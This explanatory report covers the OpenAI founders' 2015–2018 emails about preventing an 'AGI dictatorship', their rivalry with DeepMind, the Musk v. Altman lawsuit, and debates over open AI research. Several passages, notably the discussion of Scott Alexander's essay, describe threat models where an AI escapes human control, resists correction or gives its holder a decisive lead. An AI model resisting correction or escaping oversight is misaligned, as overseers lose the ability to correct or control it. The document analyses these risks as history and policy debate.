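# The OpenAI founders' private fears of an AGI dictatorship, 2015–2018

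## What are these emails, and how did they become public?

Between 2015 and 2018, four of the founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, wrote to one another about who would control the most powerful AI once somebody built it. The best-known message is an email that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on 20 September 2017, while the four were negotiating over a new company. In the text that OpenAI (2024) reprinted in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of the work that people do). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk broke off the negotiations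 the same day.

Probably few people outside OpenAI and Musk's circle had read that exchange before November 2024. It became public because Musk had sued his former partners earlier that year. Between March 2024 and May 2026, the two sides published a large body of private emails, text messages, notes of calls and extracts from Brockman's journal. Each side mostly chose material it thought would help its case. The earliest email is one Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, half a year before OpenAI existed.

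### The people and the organisations

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. It had eleven co-founders, but almost all the correspondence about control is between Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, whom this report calls "the founders". Musk, who already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the main early donor; OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his total at $38 million. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and co-chaired OpenAI's board with Musk. Sutskever, a leading researcher in neural networks, came from Google to direct the research, and Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, ran the engineering.

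Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Altman is now OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman its president. Sutskever left in 2024. So the partners who wrote the emails were competitors or opponents by the time the emails became public.

A fifth person, Shivon Zilis, also appears often in the emails. She was a technology investor who acted as the liaison between Musk and OpenAI in 2017, and much of what each side knew about the other passed through her. After a meeting with Musk on 13 July 2017, for instance, Brockman texted Zilis an account of it that evening, and she offered to follow up with Musk about possible donors. Some of Musk's positions in the autumn negotiation are recorded only in Zilis's reports of them, which are weaker evidence than emails in Musk's own words. Zilis also had ties to both sides. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*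 (2026), she later joined OpenAI's board and stepped down when Musk was preparing to launch xAI. She also had children with Musk, which became public in 2022.

The rival the founders had in mind was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, the "Demis" of the September 2017 email, led it then and still does. Google had a second AI group in those years, Google Brain, and merged the two in 2023 as Google DeepMind. In the emails, "Google", "DeepMind" and "Demis" often refer to much the same threat, though Sutskever distinguished Brain from DeepMind when he counted computers in 2017.

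### What the founders meant by AGI, and what a decisive lead is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. The founders never settled on one wording. Altman wrote in June 2015 of creating "the first general AI", and Sutskever in February 2016 of "full human level AI". Sutskever gave the fullest description in the emails indirectly, in July 2017, by listing what was still missing: a system that could use its understanding of one subject to learn another, was curious, could look for the deep causes of things as a scientist does, and could cope with situations unlike those it had trained on. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, a program with all of those abilities could do nearly any intellectual job.

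When the founders argued about who would control AGI, they had not built it and, by Sutskever's account, did not yet know how to. The result OpenAI was proudest of in the summer of 2017 was a program that beat the best human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called that win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next stage.

Control of AGI matters so much because it might give its owner a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals can neither catch up with the leader nor resist it. A company can dominate its market for twenty years and still have to obey courts, pay taxes and worry about competitors. AGI might be different, the argument goes, because software is easy to copy. An organisation with one program that can do a skilled person's work can run as many copies as its computers allow. Designing better AI is itself skilled work, so the copies could be set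 to improving their successor, and the leader would pull further ahead of rivals who still relied on human staff. The gap might eventually become too wide to close, and it could extend from AI into money, weapons and anything else that depends on skilled thinking.

That argument has weaknesses. Computers are expensive, which limits the number of copies. A rival may be only a few months behind and soon have the same tools. Secrets also leak, and a lead that others can steal may not last long enough to be decisive. Musk warned Brockman and Sutskever in July 2017 that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

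A decisive lead would create a dictatorship only if one person or a small group also controlled the organisation that held it, and nobody inside could overrule them. This is why the founders' correspondence about the fate of the world spends so much time on board seats, share percentages and who would be chief executive. On the founders' assumptions, these terms, routine in an ordinary start-up, could decide who ruled everyone else.

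### The lawsuit and the five releases

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of breaking their founding agreement by putting profit first. OpenAI responded within days with a post on its website, "OpenAI and Elon Musk" (March 2024), which made the first of the private emails public. OpenAI selected emails about money and Musk's part in the early plans. In one, from November 2015, Musk called the proposed $100 million in funding too small and urged a much bigger figure. The post contained little about dictatorship, because the dispute at that stage was over whether Musk had known that OpenAI would need a commercial arm.

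Musk dropped the state case and filed a new one in federal court. The first page of Musk's federal complaint (2024) is stamped 5 August 2024 and numbered 3:24-cv-04722. The case then moved to the court's Oakland division, and later filings use the number 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, where "YGR" stands for the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The case is usually called *Musk v. Altman*.

The second release, which made the subject famous, came in November 2024, when Musk's lawyers filed an amended complaint with emails selected by his side attached as exhibits. The exhibits run from Altman's first approach in May 2015 to the quarrels of 2017 and 2018, and they include the email about an AGI dictatorship. That email warns against Musk himself, but the exchange also supports his claim that his partners abandoned a charity. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admit that hopes of financial return had swayed them,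 and Altman replies that he remains enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The exhibits are in the public docket of the federal case, which readers can search for a fee through PACER, the US courts' system. Most of them are also free on CourtListener.

OpenAI replied on 13 December 2024 with a much longer selection, which is still on its website. The post is a timeline that runs from Musk's doubts about a nonprofit structure in November 2015 to the launch of xAI in March 2023. Besides emails, it includes text messages between Brockman and Zilis and the registration of a company that Musk had set up on 15 September 2017 to house OpenAI's work. OpenAI also reprinted the September 2017 email, and wrote in the heading that it had refused Musk's terms because they would give him unilateral control. Both sides have therefore published this email, the central document, in nearly identical words, and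 nobody in the case has treated it as a forgery.

For the next year the fight took place mostly in court filings. On 9 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) filed its formal answer and counterclaims, accusing Musk of trying to slow the company down for his own benefit. Meanwhile, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents.

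Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from Brockman's private notes in a filing in January 2026. On 16 January, OpenAI published longer extracts on its website and accused Musk of cherry-picking. The post showed Musk's quotations in context, with the words he had used in blue and the words OpenAI wanted readers to notice in red. The extracts come from notes of a call in September 2017 and from entries dated 6 November 2017, when the founders were deciding what to do after talks with Musk had failed. Unlike the earlier material, these are notes Brockman wrote for himself, with nobody to persuade. But the two sides released competing selections, and Musk's is easiest to judge when read alongside OpenAI's.

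The fifth release was the trial, which opened with jury selection in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Its rules on documents were stricter than any that had governed the blog posts. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited the parties to exhibits on lists they had filed beforehand. It normally allowed jurors to see a document only after the judge had admitted it or the parties had agreed that it was admissible. The lawyers then had to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. the same day. The parties still chose which documents to offer, but each could offer what the other had left out, and neither side alone decided what was admitted.

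The order left the lawyers to agree on how to post the exhibits. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists founding emails from 2015 in the same batch as receipts for Tesla cars and letters to Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima, two well-known figures in the video-game industry. Testimony added to the documents, and the public could hear some of it live. The court's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial*, announced an audio stream on YouTube from 4 May. Musk had already testified on 28, 29 and 30 April, so readers have to rely on transcripts and press reports for his account of the founding.

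### What the court decided

By the time the trial began, the case was much narrower than the one Musk had filed. He dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In the first, he said that he had given money for a charitable purpose and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had turned the charity into a business. In the second, he said that they had gained wealth from this which they had no right to keep. Musk asked for up to $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charity, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman.

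OpenAI answered that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, had demanded control of it, and had left when the others refused. Its lawyers said his gifts had come without conditions. According to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Altman and the other co-founders also said Musk had known of the plans all along.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for such claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they got no further than the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer. Neither the jury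 nor the judge ruled on whether the founders had broken a promise to Musk, or on whose reading of the 2017 emails was right.

The court was even further from judging the fear of an AGI dictatorship. The case was about a donor and a charity, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers meant to limit it to that. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness and a computer scientist known for work on the dangers of AI, could discuss. The judge replied that existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was outside the scope of the trial. The proceedings made the founders' private views about AGI public but did not test whether those views were sincere or sensible.

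Musk announced an appeal almost immediately. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) quotes him calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" and reports that he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Musk complains that nobody has yet decided the case on its merits, and the verdict form supports him on that point only.

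## Why did the founders fear Google DeepMind in particular?

By 2015 Google had more money, computers and researchers for AI than any competitor, and it had bought DeepMind, the laboratory that talked most openly about building AGI. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when most academics avoided the subject. According to the encyclopedia entry *Demis Hassabis*, the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then to use intelligence "to solve everything else". A nervous rival could read this as a plan for one company to end up with everything, though an admirer would see a scientist's optimism.

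DeepMind's results made the slogan easier to take seriously. In December 2013 it published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. By DeepMind's own account, the program beat a human expert at only three of them, but the same method learned all seven, whereas earlier game-playing programs could usually play only one. Google announced the next month that it was buying DeepMind. The reported price was between $400 million and $650 million, according to *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a 2026 article on the evidence about Hassabis in Musk's lawsuit.

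In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at Go, a board game that many experts had thought computers would not master for another decade. In March AlphaGo won its first two games against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol (Fortune, 2016), and it went on to win the match 4–1. OpenAI was then three months old and had nothing comparable.

People outside the founders' circle also thought Google was ahead. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes pretrial testimony in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed with a lawyer that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. In an email of July 2017 that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. But DeepMind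 depended on its parent company for computers. Sutskever wrote in the same email that DeepMind had rented 5,000 chips from Brain for AlphaGo, and that heavy use by Brain apparently reduced everyone's quota at DeepMind.

### Musk, Hassabis and Larry Page

The fullest account of the early history is Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), which relies heavily on Musk and his friends. According to Isaacson, Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and invited him to SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of dangers. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it. If Isaacson is right, Musk's fear of AI came partly from Hassabis, whom he later feared. According to a profile of Hassabis published by LGT, a private bank, the two men first met at SpaceX,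 and each argued that his own project was the most important in the world.

At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He was a close friend of Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, and often stayed at his house. By Isaacson's account, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek nevertheless tried to raise the money to stop the deal. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway. Musk's plan would presumably have left Hassabis in charge of DeepMind, so Musk's worry at this point seems to have been about Page.

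The quarrel with Page is the most famous part of the story and the hardest to put a date on. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes Musk's April 2026 testimony about it. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. When Musk called that insane, he said, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that he had told the story before, to Isaacson among others, but never under oath.

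Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Cade Metz and colleagues described what is plainly the same scene in the New York Times in December 2023, but placed it at a party in July 2015. Musk also dated it to 2015 in his testimony, according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

The date affects what the quarrel can explain. A row in 2013 would help explain Musk's attempt to block the sale of DeepMind a few months later. A row in July 2015 would have come too late for that, and too late to have started OpenAI. Altman had proposed the laboratory in May, and Musk replied "Agree on all" to a fuller plan in June, according to The Verge's guide to the trial exhibits. The same argument may have happened several times, and Musk may have merged the occasions. But judging by the documents, his claim that OpenAI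 exists because of one insult is too simple.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page debate at a party in Napa Valley, also reported the insult. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, published years before any lawsuit, he recalled Page accusing Musk of being speciesist for treating silicon minds as inferior to carbon ones. But in Tegmark's account Page was an optimist who thought digital minds would almost certainly turn out well if people left them free. The New York Times gave a darker version, in which different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. The claim that Page said human extinction would be "fine" seems to come only from Musk, and Page appears never to have given his own account in public.

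In a September 2025 deposition quoted by PC Gamer, Musk blamed the end of the friendship on the recruitment of Sutskever rather than the quarrel. He said that Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done all they could to keep Sutskever at Google, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. The same TechCrunch article notes that Fortune included Musk and Page in a 2016 list of business leaders who were secretly best friends, though according to Musk they had stopped speaking by then. The magazine's information may have been out of date.

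### The emails of 2015 and early 2016

Altman told Musk in an email on 25 May 2015 that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

In his email, Altman gave no reason for ruling out Google and did not mention DeepMind, Page or Hassabis, presumably because he thought Musk needed no persuading. Even if nobody can stop AI, it may be possible to slow it down, and a second well-funded laboratory could instead speed it up by giving Google somebody to race. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption he did not defend, that Google would handle AGI so badly that a new competitor is worth that risk.

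DeepMind came up in the correspondence later that year, when Musk and Altman were looking for a name. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Musk suggested "Freemind" to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset. In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over everyone else. Altman thought the name conveyed "the right spirit".

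On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its founding, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to kill the new laboratory by making massive counteroffers the next day to everyone who had agreed to join. He had also heard that DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, the main conference in the field. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

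Altman was passing on a rumour, and the published emails do not show how many offers DeepMind made, but the founders did act on it. In February Brockman recalled that they had raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and had asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers. He also mentioned the large sums Google had offered Sutskever, which supports Musk's later testimony on that point. Employers often try to keep staff whom a competitor wants, but this contest gave the founders direct experience of DeepMind as an opponent, competing for researchers they knew.

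On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to the other three, "The probability of DeepMind creating a deep mind increases every year." He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He did not define a "deep mind", but he probably meant AGI or something close to it. He was urging the others to recruit harder, and in the same email he advised them always to overestimate competitors, so his estimate may be deliberately high. Sutskever replied more calmly the same morning that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than talented people.

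On 21 February, Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should offer new researchers. He thought the two best scientists it did not yet have were Ian Goodfellow at Google Brain and Alex Graves, whom he called a DeepMind loyalist. Musk answered just after midnight that OpenAI should pay whatever it took or it would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy", which is the best-known line from this period. Brockman replied that he understood, and did not ask what the philosophy was.

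In another 2016 email, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, while OpenAI was in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play on a miniature football field. Two years later he was still alarmed, and predicted that OpenAI would fail against Google.

### Three fears under one name

The founders had at least three worries about Google and DeepMind between 2015 and 2018, and each calls for a different remedy. When the emails came out, The Decoder summed them up as showing Musk's concern that the two could become too dominant, which is true of some of them.

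The plainest of the three reasons is Google's market power. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People fear this kind of power in any monopoly, even one with no bad intentions, and another strong laboratory is a sensible answer to it. This reason is also the best supported, given Nadella's testimony and Sutskever's count of chips.

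Musk feared that Page would endanger human survival. If Page did not mind whether machines replaced people, he would take too few precautions, and the machines might escape everyone's control. No human would then be dictator, because humans would be dead or powerless. A second laboratory would reduce this risk only if it were more careful than Google, and it could increase the risk if competition made both laboratories hurry.

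The founders also feared that Hassabis himself might rule, through an AI that obeyed him. This is almost the reverse of the fear about Page, though Musk held both at once about the same company. It is less explicit in the early emails than later readers have assumed. PC Gamer attributes the "one mind" philosophy to Hassabis, but Musk wrote "their", and the mind could just as easily be a single superintelligent system in charge of everything, whereas Musk wanted many AIs serving many people. The fear that Hassabis personally might create a dictatorship is explicit only in the September 2017 email, in which Sutskever and Brockman attributed it to Musk and said that they shared it.

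A Hassabis dictatorship also faced a practical obstacle, because Hassabis was an employee. Page and Brin held most of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and could have dismissed him, and Google owned the computers. To rule through AGI, he would first have had to take it from his employers. He could conceivably have done so if AGI were powerful enough to let whoever ran it ignore shareholders, but the founders never discuss this step in their surviving emails from 2015 and 2016.

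### Was the charge against Hassabis fair?

Much of the evidence that Musk suspected Hassabis personally comes from people who had fallen out with Musk. Brockman testified in May 2026 that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner with him and Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" As a defendant, Brockman had reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support him on the fixation. Penguin Random House, which publishes Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), also says Musk at times regarded Hassabis as an "evil genius". Hassabis's old games studio made a comedy game called *Evil Genius*, in which the player is a villain bent on world domination, but the game isn't evidence of his plans.

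Accusations about Hassabis's conduct are scarcer. The most specific are in messages that Zilis sent Musk in early 2018, quoted in *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Passing on rumours from Altman and others, she wrote that some people avoided company email because they did not trust Hassabis not to spy on it, and that part of his inner group met without phones in a London coffee shop to talk away from him. She saw "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed him down. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis in any meaningful way. The rumours had passed through at least one competitor before they reached Musk, and even if true, they would show that some colleagues distrusted Hassabis, which is far from showing that he wanted to be a dictator.

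The actions Hassabis and his co-founders took over control of the technology mostly count against the fear. When they sold DeepMind, they made Google agree to an ethics board to oversee the technology. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Suleyman pressed Google for one harder than DeepMind's other leaders did. The board failed. Isaacson and the New York Times both report that it met only once, at SpaceX, and Google never published a list of members. Musk was a member and concluded that the board was worthless, but he was hardly a neutral judge, since it met in 2015, when he was helping to set up a competitor.

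DeepMind's leaders then tried to gain more independence from Google. The New York Times reported that they attempted to break away in 2017, and that Google responded by raising their pay. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the negotiations had gone on for years and that Google had just ended them. One of the DeepMind founders' ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI so powerful. Musk had said much the same to Hassabis from the closet in Los Angeles.

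This evidence can also be read against Hassabis. Freeing DeepMind from Page would have left him with more power unless the new structure let someone else overrule him, and the plan never got far enough to settle whether it would. But a man who wanted AGI for himself had little reason to ask for an ethics board with outsiders such as Musk on it.

Hassabis also argued with Musk directly. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his partners an email criticising their promise to give AI research away. The sender's name was blacked out when the email was released in 2024, but *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* identifies him as Hassabis. He warned that open publication was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous, and he asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments. His advice was self-interested, since secrecy suited the company in the lead, but the objection was serious,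 and Sutskever conceded part of it within the hour.

Hassabis appears not to have answered the charge of dictatorship directly since the emails came out. The nearest thing to a reply is Mallaby's book, for which he gave more than thirty hours of interviews. Mallaby also spoke to critics and rivals, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* complains that the portrait is meant to reassure readers that they would rather see Hassabis reach AGI first than Musk or Altman. The Wire's review lists the failed arrangements for controlling AI that Mallaby describes, including Hassabis's own hope for a body modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund and run together.

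Hassabis has continued to call for some form of outside control. In July 2026, Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported his latest proposal. Three weeks later, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he was stepping down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman, while Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

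## How was OpenAI meant to keep AGI out of one group's hands?

To counter Google, the founders planned to build AGI before anyone else and then put it in as many hands as possible. Altman set this out in an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, a month after first approaching him. The new laboratory's mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. Musk agreed to the whole plan that night.

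### The plans for a board

According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The head of the research team probably shouldn't be one of the five. The researchers would get a good salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth did not depend on what they built. They would also keep discussing which work to publish and which to hold back, so even the first version of the plan did not promise to publish everything.

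This is a sensible protection against the profit motive but a weak one against a small group with too much power, because the five were themselves a small group. Altman's email includes no procedure for removing them and names nobody they would answer to. They would also have had full discretion in the hardest cases, such as whether to hand AGI to a government or use it to stop a rival from building another.

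In October Altman suggested a separate Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members and perhaps three more over the next year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, presumably a reference to missile systems that launch only when two people each turn a key. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

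By 20 November the power to give the second approval for a release seems to have moved to the main board. In an email that day, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a nonprofit with Musk, Sutskever and himself as directors, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected to the laboratory's ties to Y Combinator and to paying staff in that company's shares, but he did not comment on the safety rule.

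The three insiders would have chosen the two outsiders and could have outvoted them. More seriously, the rule dealt only with release. It would have stopped a researcher from publishing a dangerous program against the board's wishes, but directors who wanted to keep the program for themselves could have followed the rule and never approved its release. An AGI dictatorship would come from a group keeping AGI to itself, and nothing in the 2015 proposals would have forced the board to share it.

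### Why many AIs were supposed to be safer than one

Brockman explained the reasoning most clearly on 21 March 2016, when he sent Musk draft answers for a magazine's fact-checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk approved the wording, and Altman had told the press much the same at OpenAI's launch.

Suppose a thousand companies, governments and universities have AI of similar strength, and one of them uses its AI to break into banks and power stations. The others can use their own AIs to find the intruder, repair the damage and fix the security holes. Together they are far more capable than the attacker, which will probably lose or never try. If the attacker has the only such AI, nobody can respond this way. The argument holds even if most people aren't especially good, as long as they object to somebody else ruling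 them.

This plan requires the AIs to stay roughly equal and do what their owners want. It also requires that defence not be much harder than attack, which is doubtful for some weapons. For example, a thousand well-meaning laboratories might not be able to stop one from spreading an engineered disease. People still disagree about this in the debate over open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the objection that criminals could use these models for hacking or terrorism, and the reply that good people can use them to defend themselves.

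Giving everyone the same program would not make them equal either, because people with more computers can do more with it, and Google, the company OpenAI existed to counterbalance, had far more than anyone else. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, pointed this out in early 2018 in an email that Musk forwarded to Sutskever and Brockman. According to The Verge, Karpathy warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

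### The period before sharing

The founders would have to build the first AGI before they could share it. From the day it worked until others had something comparable, a handful of people would hold the power that the plan was supposed to disperse. The danger would be small if that period lasted a week and the AI was only a little better than human experts, but if it lasted a year and the AI could design its own successors, those people might never have to share anything.

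The founders could have shortened the time any one group was far ahead by publishing as they went along, but then OpenAI might not have been first. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that exclusive access to one start-up's chips could put it far ahead of the competition. With enough money, he thought, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He may well have wanted that lead for good reasons, and Google might otherwise have had it. But wide distribution would then have depended on the leader choosing to give up its lead.

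Governments had a small and vague part in the plan. In June 2015, Altman advised waiting to release a letter calling for AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. In July 2017, Brockman sketched a path from a nonprofit to a company and then to a "government project", with two question marks for the date. In the public part of the email, he did not explain how to keep the government from becoming the one group that held AGI.

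### Alexander's case against openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known attack on its plan, *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). It opens with a parable set in 1920, in which some rich and clever people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine and post instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong blows up half the world, and within a week the rest is destroyed too.

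Alexander then described a race between two inventors. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests saves time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

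How bad this is depends partly on how fast AI improves. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks. Alexander's example starts lower, with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In a slow takeoff, he conceded, there would probably be many AIs of similar strength, people could adjust them as they went, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. In a hard takeoff, people would lose control of the AIs almost as soon as the first useful one appeared, so giving everyone a copy would achieve nothing.

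Alexander expected a hard takeoff mainly because of the history of evolution. He wrote that it took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that much of the difference between animal and human intelligence came from brain size, which programmers could increase by changing a number in the code. The comparison is loose, because people who made spears 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and nuclear weapons came from knowledge built up over many generations. Simulating more neurons also takes more chips and electricity. But he needed only to show that a hard takeoff was possible, because even a modest chance of extinction would make openness too risky.

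He also thought that the founders had skipped the control problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI do what people intend. When they discussed who would "use" superhuman AI, they assumed that somebody could. If Google Maps tells a driver to go over a cliff, Google corrects the program, but an AI cleverer than its makers might resist correction. Tests on a weak version might not reveal how a much stronger one would behave. He wrote that if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, he would be so relieved that he would hardly mind who it was.

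Alexander saw little reason for openness as a safeguard against dictatorship, whether AI progressed slowly or quickly. If progress is slow, he argued, the government will notice a company that is becoming too powerful and will regulate it or break it up, so there is no need to give AI to everyone. A company could overpower the government only if its AI advanced too fast for officials to react, but in such a fast takeoff, free distribution would hand dangerous research to the worst people.

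The dilemma is clever but leaves out a middle case. Progress over a year or two might be slow enough for people to keep control of their AIs but too fast for a legislature to keep up, and there the founders' approach could help. Alexander also relied on the government to stop a dictator without considering that the government might become one. He seemed largely unworried about a secret takeover by Google, since he doubted that Larry Page would be worse than many existing rulers and thought extinction would be far worse. He pointed out that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and had mostly failed to exploit that advantage. But American presidents faced elections, and the monopoly lasted only four years.

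Others interested in AI safety took the danger of concentrated power more seriously. In *Clopen AI*, a piece for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) reported that opinion in the field was divided on openness and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI.

### The exchange of 2 January 2016

The founders discussed Alexander's essay because Hassabis linked to it in his email to Musk about openness. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the copy from the trial record, which carries Hassabis's name. Hassabis wrote that there were many good arguments why open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". He cited the essay for some of the more obvious points and said there were other important considerations.

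Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes after it arrived. Sutskever answered about 45 minutes later. He summarised Alexander's worry that, if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an overwhelming amount of hardware. He did not dispute it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

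Five minutes later Musk replied, "Yup". The exchange, from Hassabis's email to Musk's agreement, took just under an hour. The published thread contains no comment from Altman or Brockman, and no answer from Musk to Hassabis.

In its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever and Musk's reply, "Yup", as evidence that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange supports that claim, but a one-word reply is weak evidence of when Musk expected OpenAI to become less open, or by how much. The main text of the post ends the quotation just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment, which makes his position look more high-minded than it was.

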